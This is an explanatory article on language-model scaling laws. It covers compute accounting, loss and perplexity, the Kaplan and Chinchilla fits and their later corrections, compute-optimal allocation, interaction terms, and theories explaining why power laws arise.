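# Scaling laws for language models: how performance grows with model size, data and training compute, and what this predicts about AI agents

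## What is scaled and what is measured

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how good those probabilities will be from the size of the model, the amount of text it trains on and the computation used in training. Researchers find such a formula by training many models of different sizes, plotting the results and fitting a curve. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the prediction error of models at OpenAI fell along a simple curve called a power law, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude.

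*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) points out that a developer can usually train its largest model only once. The developer therefore has to choose the model's size and amount of training data beforehand, using scaling laws fitted to smaller runs. Someone who knows a future model's computing budget can also use the laws to estimate its prediction error. It is harder to predict what the model will be able to do, and most of the dispute about scaling is over that.

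### Tokens, parameters and compute

Models read text as tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, or punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which turned 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. D is the number of tokens a model trains on.

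A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and N is how many it has. During training, the model predicts the next token of a passage, and an algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the true next token more probable. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that all this takes. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, another 4N. Each token therefore costs about 6N operations, and the whole training run costs

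C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. For Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10²³. Hoffmann and colleagues put the actual figure at 5.76 × 10²³, so the estimate is about an eighth too low, which hardly matters on curves that span many powers of ten.

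Some of the gap arises because the rule leaves out operations whose number grows with the length of the passage the model is processing. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only part of the network, N should count only the parameters that are active for a given token. In Meta's Llama 4 Scout, that is about 17 billion out of 109 billion, according to Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*.

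### Loss

The usual measure of prediction error is the loss, in full the average cross-entropy per token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token, and that a model gives the true next tokens these (invented) probabilities:

| Text so far | True next token | Probability from the model | Negative natural logarithm |
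|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 3.07 nats. The nat is the unit used when the logarithms are natural ones. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here about 21.5, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it had to pick among 21 or 22 equally likely tokens. Loss and perplexity carry the same information on different scales, so some charts label the loss "log-perplexity".

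A token that the model predicted with certainty adds nothing to the loss, and each halving of the probability adds 0.69. If a second model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.01, the loss on the sentence would drop to 2.84 and the perplexity to about 17. Only the probability of the token that came next enters the sum, so on this sentence a model that also gave high probability to "coffee" and "music" scores no better than one that gave it to nonsense words. Over millions of sentences the first model scores better, because some of them continue with "coffee".

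The loss also measures how well the model could compress the text. A good code can store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so the three tokens above would take about 13 bits, and a better predictor would need fewer. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, therefore describes training a language model as training a compressor. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes loss as a measure of progress that developers could share.

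A model can memorise text it has trained on, so researchers measure loss on held-out data, meaning text kept out of the training set. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their curves to training loss instead. Their models never completed a full pass through the data, so each passage was new when the model first predicted it, and the training loss was a fair estimate of the held-out loss. Keeping test text out of the training data is harder when models train on most of the public internet. OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed held-out set from its own private codebase, as Cotra and Denain (2026) describe in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used only text newer than the knowledge cutoff of every model compared.

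### The floor under the loss

No amount of training brings the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. The phrase "I really like", for example, can continue in many ways. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that even a predictor that knew the exact probability of each continuation would have a loss above zero.

Suppose that after some phrase exactly two words are possible, each half of the time. The best possible predictor gives each a probability of 0.5 and has an average loss of 0.693. A model that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 has an average loss of 0.916. Of that, 0.693 comes from the language and is called the irreducible loss, written E. The other 0.223 comes from the model's mistake and is called the reducible loss. In information theory, the irreducible loss is the entropy of the text, and the reducible loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence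 between the true probabilities and the model's. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives this split as an exact identity that holds for any model.

Scaling can shrink only the reducible part of the loss. The entropy is a property of the text, but it also depends on how much of the text the model can see. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that extra context never raises it. If a model reads a whole chapter rather than a single line before it predicts the next word, the entropy is lower or, at worst, unchanged.

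Nobody can measure E directly for real text. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) fits it as a constant along with the rest of the curve, with a different value for each kind of data. Any estimate of E is therefore an extrapolation to infinite data and compute, and its accuracy depends on the fitted curve.

### Comparing losses

The lowest achievable loss depends on the text, so losses of 2.0 and 2.5 on different collections can't show which of two models is better. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built the Paloma benchmark to measure loss on 546 domains of English and code, rather than assume that loss on one kind of text carries over to others. Comparing losses on the same text can also mislead, because a model with more code in its training data will tend to predict code better, whatever else it can do. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*,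 Patel and Han (2026) compared models with different training collections, so they used benchmark questions rather than loss on a fixed dataset.

Losses are also hard to compare between models with different tokenizers. Loss is an average per token, and a tokenizer that cuts text into smaller pieces spreads the same total uncertainty over more tokens. On one standard test text, Taylor and McCoy counted 288,768 tokens with Llama 3's tokenizer and 328,704 with that of Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. Mixtral 8x7B had a raw perplexity of 4.10, which looks better than the 4.74 of Google's Gemma 3 27B. After Taylor and McCoy converted both to Llama's token count, Mixtral had 4.99 and Gemma had the better score, 4.90. The usual remedy is to add up the loss over the whole text and divide by the number of characters or bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The same problem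 can affect comparisons between one company's own models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's published losses may not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o.

These problems affect trends less than levels. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text unlike the training set, the losses were higher by a roughly constant amount but fell along with the training-set loss. Ivanov measured the base models behind 19 openly available reasoning models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, and the choice of text made little difference to the trend he was studying.

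### Power laws and small exponents

A power law has the form y = a × x^(−b). Here y is the reducible loss, x is the quantity being scaled (parameters, tokens or compute), and b is the exponent. Multiplying x by ten multiplies y by 10^(−b), wherever on the curve one starts. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line with slope −b.

Such curves are older than large language models. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured them at Baidu in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Error fell as a power of the amount of training data, with exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas most theory had predicted 0.5 or 1.

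The size of the exponent decides how expensive progress is. To halve the reducible loss, x must grow by a factor of 2^(1/b):

| Exponent b | Growth in x that halves the reducible loss | Fall in reducible loss when x doubles | Fall when x grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 1,050,000 times | 3% | 11% |
| 0.18 | about 47 times | 12% | 34% |
| 0.35 | about 7.2 times | 22% | 55% |

Hestness and colleagues found an exponent of 0.35 for image classification. Kaplan and colleagues found only 0.05 for language models as compute grew, but *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) notes that Kaplan's formula had no floor. Most later work adds one, as a constant for the irreducible loss, and this changes the exponent considerably. Suppose that ten times the compute lowers a loss from 3.0 to 2.9. Without a floor, the loss falls by 3%. With a floor of 2.0, the reducible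 loss falls by 10%, from 1.0 to 0.9, and the fitted exponent is about three times as large. Any comparison of exponents from the two kinds of formula should note this difference.

Researchers have to determine by experiment how far the line stays straight. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the power law a local empirical model whose slope can differ between regimes. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of their data but said the curve would have to flatten eventually.

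### Three uses of compute, and agents

The rule C ≈ 6ND and the losses above all concern pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text. Developers now use compute in two further places. One is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written by Anthropic's chief science officer, says models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code during RL, and stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage at all. Pretraining loss can therefore leave out large gains in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores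 as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to RL.

Compute is also used for inference, which is running the finished model. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, since the model's weights don't need to be updated. A model of Chinchilla's size that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so about 420 million such answers would use as much compute as its training did. A user can use more compute on a question without anyone training a new model, by having the model reason for longer or make a hundred attempts instead of one.

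An agent is a model that uses inference compute to work toward a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. The model only produces tokens. Software called the harness picks out the tokens that request an action, such as opening a file or running a program, carries out the action, and appends the output to the text the model reads next. A chatbot asked about a software fault replies once, while an agent asked to fix it reads the code, changes a line, runs the tests, finds that two fail and tries something else, perhaps for hours. If it acts on a false belief about which file contains the fault or whether the last change worked, all the work that follows can be wasted.

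More training compute lowers a model's loss. A lower loss should lead to more correct answers and to beliefs that are more accurate, more complete and less overconfident, which should in turn help an agent complete longer tasks. The scaling laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann cover the first step, from compute to loss.

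## The fitted laws and how to split a compute budget

With a fixed compute budget, developers can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more, because the budget fixes only the product of parameters and tokens (C ≈ 6ND). In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most new compute into larger models. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, and trained Chinchilla to test the claim. Later work has mostly supported Hoffmann and colleagues, although it also corrected the constants in their formula.

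### Kaplan's laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

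Scale mattered much more. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate law for each quantity, making sure each time that the other quantities did not hold the model back:

| Quantity scaled | Conditions | Fitted loss | Fall in loss per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | Plenty of data, training almost until the loss stops falling | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 5.1% |
| Tokens, D | Large model, training stopped once held-out loss stops falling | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 6.4% |
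| Compute, C | Best model size for each budget | (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.050 | 3.4% |

These formulas have no floor, so the percentages apply to the whole loss. They also don't show how to divide a budget between model size and data. To work that out, Kaplan and colleagues found the model size that gave the lowest loss at each level of compute. This size grew as C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for the data. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

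Their reason was that a large model needed fewer tokens than a small one to reach a given loss. The most efficient use of compute was therefore to train a very large model and stop early, when its loss was still about 10% above the level where it would have settled. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data".

Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their laws could not all hold forever. If the number of tokens grows only as C^0.27, the data law implies that loss falls no faster than about C^(−0.03), while the compute law predicts that it falls as C^(−0.05). Above some budget, the compute law therefore predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that this happens at around 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the laws to break down there or earlier. That point was "many orders of magnitude away" in 2020,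 but Chinchilla was trained with two-thirds of that compute in 2022.

By then developers had trained several very large models on about as much text as GPT-3. Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters, on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter.

### Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to more than 400 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

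The first method was to train each size of model for four different lengths of time, find the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, and fit power laws to the model sizes and token counts of those runs. The best model size N and the best token count D both grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

Next they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and used each to train models of different sizes, with fewer tokens for the larger models. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to the losses plotted against model size and took its lowest point as the best size. Across budgets, the best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.51.

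Finally, they fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Under this fit, the optimal N grows as compute to the power 0.46, and the optimal D as compute to the power 0.54.

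According to all three methods, a model trained with ten times the compute should have roughly three times the parameters and train on roughly three times the tokens. For Gopher's compute budget, the methods give an optimal size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters, while Gopher has 280 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model at the upper end of that range on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher.

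Chinchilla beat Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of test texts. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was 7.16, compared with 7.75 for Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which might include more of the test material, so they gave more weight to question-answering. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, with Chinchilla doing worse in only four subjects.

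Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with the same training compute, though it was a quarter of the size and took about a quarter as much compute to run. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also had a slightly different tokenizer, data mix and training algorithm. It also included only two models, with none in between to check the curve.

### Deriving the best split

The best split follows from Hoffmann's formula with a little calculus. If C is fixed, then D = C/(6N), and the loss depends on N alone:

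L(N) = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β.

A larger N shrinks the second term. It also enlarges the third, because each token now costs more and the budget pays for fewer of them. The loss is lowest where the derivative is zero, which works out as

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by just as much as 1% more tokens. Both cost 1% more compute, so a developer gains nothing by trading one for the other. Combining this condition with D = C/(6N) gives

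N_opt = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of compute, so the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. If β is larger than α, the data term of the loss falls faster with extra tokens than the parameter term does with extra parameters, so more of the new compute should go to parameters. With the optimal split, both terms shrink at the same rate, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

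### The corrected constants

Hoffmann's published constants did not fit Hoffmann's own data well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, discovered this at the research group Epoch AI without access to the original numbers. They took a chart from the paper, read each model's position from the image file and its loss from the colour of the dot, and recovered 245 runs. They then dropped five with unusually high losses and refitted the formula to the other 240:

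| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

One clue was that the published margins of error were far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu estimated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs. The original constants also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

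Hoffmann's team confirmed that the poor fit arose because their program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them. This made the values so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The refit gives about 20 tokens per parameter and brings the third method into line with the other two.

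### A worked example

With the refitted constants, α + β is 0.7136, so the best N grows as C^0.513 and the best D as C^0.487. G comes to 0.1196. For a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than twice Chinchilla's, C/6 is 1.667 × 10²³ and

N_opt = 0.1196 × (1.667 × 10²³)^0.5126 ≈ 9.6 × 10¹⁰.

That is 96 billion parameters. Dividing 1.667 × 10²³ by this number gives 1.74 trillion tokens. The same steps for a budget ten times as large complete the table:

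| | C = 10²⁴ FLOP | C = 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of parameters | 96 billion | 312 billion |
| Best number of tokens | 1.74 trillion | 5.34 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 18 | 17 |
| Loss due to limited size, A/N^α | 0.073 | 0.048 |
| Loss due to limited data, B/D^β | 0.069 | 0.046 |
| Reducible loss | 0.143 | 0.095 |
| Total loss, with E = 1.817 | 1.960 | 1.912 |

Ten times the compute removes 34% of the reducible loss but lowers the total loss by only 2.4%, or 0.048 nats. Most of the remaining loss is the irreducible floor, E. Hoffmann's original estimate of E and the refitted one differ by 0.124 nats, nearly as much as the entire reducible loss of the smaller model in the table.

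By the formula's estimate, limited data also added more to Gopher's loss than limited size did, 0.132 compared with 0.050. For Chinchilla, the two amounts are nearly equal, at 0.075 and 0.081. With the best split between model size and data, about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly half the compute used to train Gopher, would have been enough to match its loss.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Kaplan and Hoffmann both trained Transformers to predict text, but Kaplan found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and Hoffmann found C^0.50. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run because this improves the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had planned this decline for runs of about 130 billion tokens and took losses from earlier points, where the learning rate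 was still high. Those losses were worse than a short run would have reached with a decline planned for its own length, so Hoffmann and colleagues argued that Kaplan had underestimated how well models perform when trained on less data.

Two later studies found that this was not the main reason. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) looked at how each team counted parameters. A language model begins with an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this table out of N because the trend looked cleaner without it. The table can be half of a model with 20 million parameters, but it is a negligible part of one with hundreds of billions. Leaving it out therefore shrinks the count proportionally much more for small models than for large ones, which makes the best size seem to grow faster with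 compute than it does.

To see if this was enough to explain the gap, Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's range of sizes, then counted parameters in Kaplan's way. The best size appeared to grow as C^0.74 with Hoffmann's constants, or C^0.78 with Besiroglu's, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five real models with fewer than 5 million parameters each. Counting every parameter gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74.

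Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, took a more expensive route and reproduced Kaplan's experiment with models of up to 901 million parameters. Across more than 900 training runs, they changed one part of the set-up after another until they arrived at Hoffmann's answer. On a dataset of web text called RefinedWeb, the exponent moved like this:

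| Set-up | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.84 |
| Compute for the last layer included | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decline matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Constant learning rate, with settings tuned for each model size | 0.50 |

The starting point is above 0.73 because Kaplan's raw result was 0.88. Correcting for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between updates to its weights, lowered that to 0.73.

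The last layer of a model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's compute count excluded this layer and the embeddings. In Porian's study, the last layer accounted for about 90% of the compute in the smallest models and about 10% in the largest.

Warmup is the opening part of a training run, when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. For small models this was longer than the whole run should have been, so these models needed more tokens than they would have in a well-planned run. The large batches caused a similar problem, since half a million tokens per batch left the small models with only a few hundred weight updates.

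Hoffmann's explanation was that the decline of the learning rate hadn't been matched to the length of each run. When Porian and colleagues matched it, the exponent moved only from 0.60 to 0.57. They then reached 0.50 with a learning rate that didn't decline at all. Hoffmann was right that the decline lowers the loss, but it hardly changes which model size is best.

All of these effects shrink as models grow, so the mistakes would have made little difference in a study of large models. They mattered because Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated from small models to GPT-3's scale and beyond.

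### Training smaller models for longer

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that serves a model to millions of people also uses about 2N operations for every token the model processes, so a smaller model saves compute for as long as it is in use.

The formula can put a price on this. Each model below reaches the same loss of 1.960 as the 96-billion-parameter model in the worked example:

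| Parameters | Tokens needed | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Compute per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 18 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10¹¹ |
| 48 billion | 4.4 trillion | 91 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 24 billion | 31 trillion | about 1,300 | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 × 10¹⁰ |

Halving the model's size takes 26% more training compute but halves the compute needed for each token the model processes after training. The savings make up for the extra training after about 2.7 trillion tokens of use, or 270 million answers of 10,000 tokens each. Halving the size again more than triples the training compute, and the model would have to process another 67 trillion tokens before the savings made up for it. Below about 14 billion parameters, the formula predicts that no amount of data would be enough, because the loss from limited size alone exceeds the target.

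Porian and colleagues cite work by Sardana and Frankle that adds expected use to the calculation and also favours smaller models. The more use a developer expects, the stronger the case for a small model trained on more data. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, close to 1,900 per parameter. Models that reason at length and agents that work for hours process many more tokens per task than a chatbot does, which further favours a small model. The supply of text may limit this approach, since the formula does not cover repeated passes over the same data.

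### How far to trust a fit

OpenAI tested such a prediction on GPT-4. Its 2023 technical report describes fitting a power law in compute, plus a constant for the irreducible loss, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, and the final loss on its internal code was close to the curve. It also predicted a coding score, which is harder than predicting loss. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or compute, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

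Porian and colleagues ran a smaller public test of the same kind. They used their laws to choose the size and settings of a 901-million-parameter model, trained it with more compute than any model in the fit, and found that its loss matched the predicted trend. Fits to their less carefully tuned experiments extrapolated poorly. A smooth curve therefore depends partly on good settings at every size. A developer who tunes large models better than small ones, or the reverse, may see a trend that scale did not cause.

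The loss is easier to predict than the best split, because the loss changes little near that split. Under the refitted formula, a model half or twice the ideal size trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has a loss only 0.004 nats above the minimum. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by about 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random starting point. With that much noise, experiments can't locate the best split precisely. Besiroglu and colleagues found that at 10²⁶ FLOP their fit was consistent with an optimum anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

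Loss changes little near the ideal model size, so moderate errors in size waste little compute. According to the formula, a model half or twice the ideal size wastes about a sixth of its compute. Gopher was about four times too large, which wasted half of its compute.

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from choices that readers rarely see. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed work on scaling laws and concluded that the equation, the training set-up and the fitting method can each change a study's conclusions, including the best number of tokens per parameter. Examples include the problem in Hoffmann's fitting program and Besiroglu's decision to drop five runs with very little data per parameter. Including those runs raises β from 0.37 to 0.45 and makes B six times as large, with a standard error five times B itself, but the best ratio at Chinchilla's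 scale barely changes, to 25.6 tokens per parameter. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) applies the statistician Leo Breiman's term "Rashomon effect" to scaling laws. The term means that quite different models describe the same data about equally well.

A small percentage error in predicted loss can also be as large as the gain from a big increase in compute. MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* reports, based on more than 1,000 fitted scaling laws, that an error of about 4% is near the best a developer can expect. On a loss of 1.96, that is 0.08 nats, as much as the formula in the worked example predicts from a hundred times more compute. A prediction within 4% can still be useful for choosing between two quite different designs, but it is little help in judging whether the next tenfold increase in compute will lower the loss by the predicted 0.048 nats. GPT-4's prediction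 had to be more accurate than that to be informative, and it could be, because OpenAI extrapolated from a single series of similar models.

### When size and data interact

Hoffmann's formula adds the loss from limited size to the loss from limited data, assuming that neither affects the other. Doubling the data should then lower the loss by the same amount for a tiny model as for a huge one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this assumption at Meta on 404 training runs from an earlier project, with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. They estimated that extra data helped larger models more almost everywhere in this range, so increasing size and data together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains.

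Kaplan's formula for N and D did include an interaction, because it raised the sum of its two terms to a power. Videau and colleagues put that feature back into Hoffmann's formula:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

When k is 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. When k is below 1, larger models gain more from extra data, as in Meta's measurements. Videau and colleagues call it the Skaling law. They fitted both formulas to the cheaper runs, in the same way, and compared their predictions for runs they had held back. They did this for the 404 runs and again for 134 runs of their own:

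| Runs held back | Average error, Hoffmann's form | Average error, Skaling law |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier project: larger models | 1.48% | 0.47% |
| Earlier project: more data | 1.98% | 0.88% |
| Earlier project: much more of both | 2.46% | 2.31% |
| Meta's own: larger models | 0.83% | 0.39% |
| Meta's own: more data | 1.44% | 0.58% |
| Meta's own: much more of both | 5.17% | 0.70% |

The new law was better in every row. The third and last rows matter most to a developer planning a much larger model. Of these, the improvement was small on the earlier project's runs and large on Meta's own runs, but the large improvement was based on just three models. The evidence is stronger for moderate extrapolation, where the error fell by half or more in all four comparisons.

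A separate project, *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), also found that Hoffmann's formula fitted badly when N or D was extreme, and that the Skaling law gave better predictions for a 1.7-billion-parameter model left out of the fit. *Predictable Scale (Part II)*, the source of the 404 runs, introduced a more complicated formula called Farseer and reported that it extrapolated better than Hoffmann's. But when Videau and colleagues refitted Farseer to the same project's runs, it predicted results for larger models and for more data less accurately than Hoffmann's formula, and results for much more of both about equally well.

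The Skaling law also reduces the compute needed for experiments. Most of the compute in a scaling study goes into the largest models trained on the most data. Videau and colleagues left those out and kept only small models trained on varying amounts of data and models of varying size trained on little data. On the earlier project's runs, this took about a tenth of the compute. The Skaling law still predicted larger models to within 0.9%, while the error of Hoffmann's formula rose to 4.3%.

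Raising the sum to a power does not move its minimum, so the best split is derived the same way. But the fitted constants differ, and the effect of that difference grows with scale. Videau and colleagues report that at the compute levels of today's leading models, the best number of tokens per parameter can differ between the two laws by a factor of 100. That corresponds to a model ten times too large or too small, far outside the range of sizes where the loss barely changes. By the refitted formula, such a mistake at 10²⁴ FLOP would waste more than four-fifths of the compute.

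Hoffmann's formula is least accurate when model size and training data are most out of balance, as in small models trained on huge amounts of text. The 24-billion-parameter model in the table above, with 1,300 tokens per parameter, is much further from balance than Chinchilla was, so its compute estimate is the least certain in the table. A developer planning such a model should fit a law to small models trained at similar ratios rather than rely on constants from 2022.

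## Why the curves are power laws

The fitted formulas describe how loss falls but don't explain why. An explanation could help developers judge how far a curve extends beyond the measured range. It might also show how to make loss fall faster, as Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) point out in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*. Researchers have proposed at least five explanations. Some attribute the power law to patterns in the data and others to the way neural networks learn. The explanations also differ on whether different data would change the exponent.

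### Finer resolution

Suppose a model has to learn how temperature varies across a map. It could divide the map into squares and store one value for each. Halving the width of the squares would take four times as many of them, and in d dimensions, halving the width of the cells would take 2^d times as many.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, apply this picture to neural networks. They assume that a network maps its input onto a surface, the data manifold, whose d dimensions are the features that matter for the task. With N parameters, the network can divide the surface into about N cells, each with a width s proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network fits a sloping line within each cell rather than a single value, its error is proportional to s². The reducible loss is proportional to the square of the error, and therefore to s⁴, or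 N^(−4/d), which gives an exponent of 4/d.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this with random "teacher" networks that had between 2 and 19 inputs. They trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate each teacher, and estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' internal activations. The exponents closely matched 4/d, both for the students and for small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

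Language fits the theory less well. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small version of GPT-2. The theory allows this because 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent, and a network can learn faster when the function has a simple structure. But Besiroglu's exponent of 0.348, from a formula that includes a floor on the loss, implies only about 12 dimensions, much further from 90. Barkeshli and colleagues also doubt that the idea applies to text, since sequences of separate tokens don't obviously lie on a smooth surface.

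*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to training data. As the number of examples D grows, the distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d). In the paper's experiments, adding noise to images strongly changed the data exponent, while merging the image categories into broader ones did not. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the task. On standard image datasets, however, the match between the exponent and the measured dimension was unclear.

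### Many small skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that knowledge comes in separate units, such as a fact or a rule for continuing a numbered list. A network has either learned a unit or not, and it learns the most frequently useful units first. If these frequencies follow a power law, the loss does too.

As a simple example, suppose each token needs exactly one skill, and the share of tokens that need the kth most common skill is proportional to k^(−1.35). If the model lacks the skill a token needs, its loss on that token is 1 nat higher.

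| Skills learned | How often the last of them is needed | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% of tokens | 0.711 |
| 10 | 1.3% of tokens | 0.363 |
| 100 | 1 token in 1,700 | 0.165 |
| 1,000 | 1 token in 39,000 | 0.074 |
| 10,000 | 1 token in 870,000 | 0.033 |

The model learns each skill completely in one step, so every gain is sudden. But the tenth skill removes only 3.4% of the remaining loss, and the thousandth removes 0.035%, so the steps look like a smooth curve on a chart. Beyond the first few skills, learning ten times as many lowers the reducible loss by about 55%, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.35.

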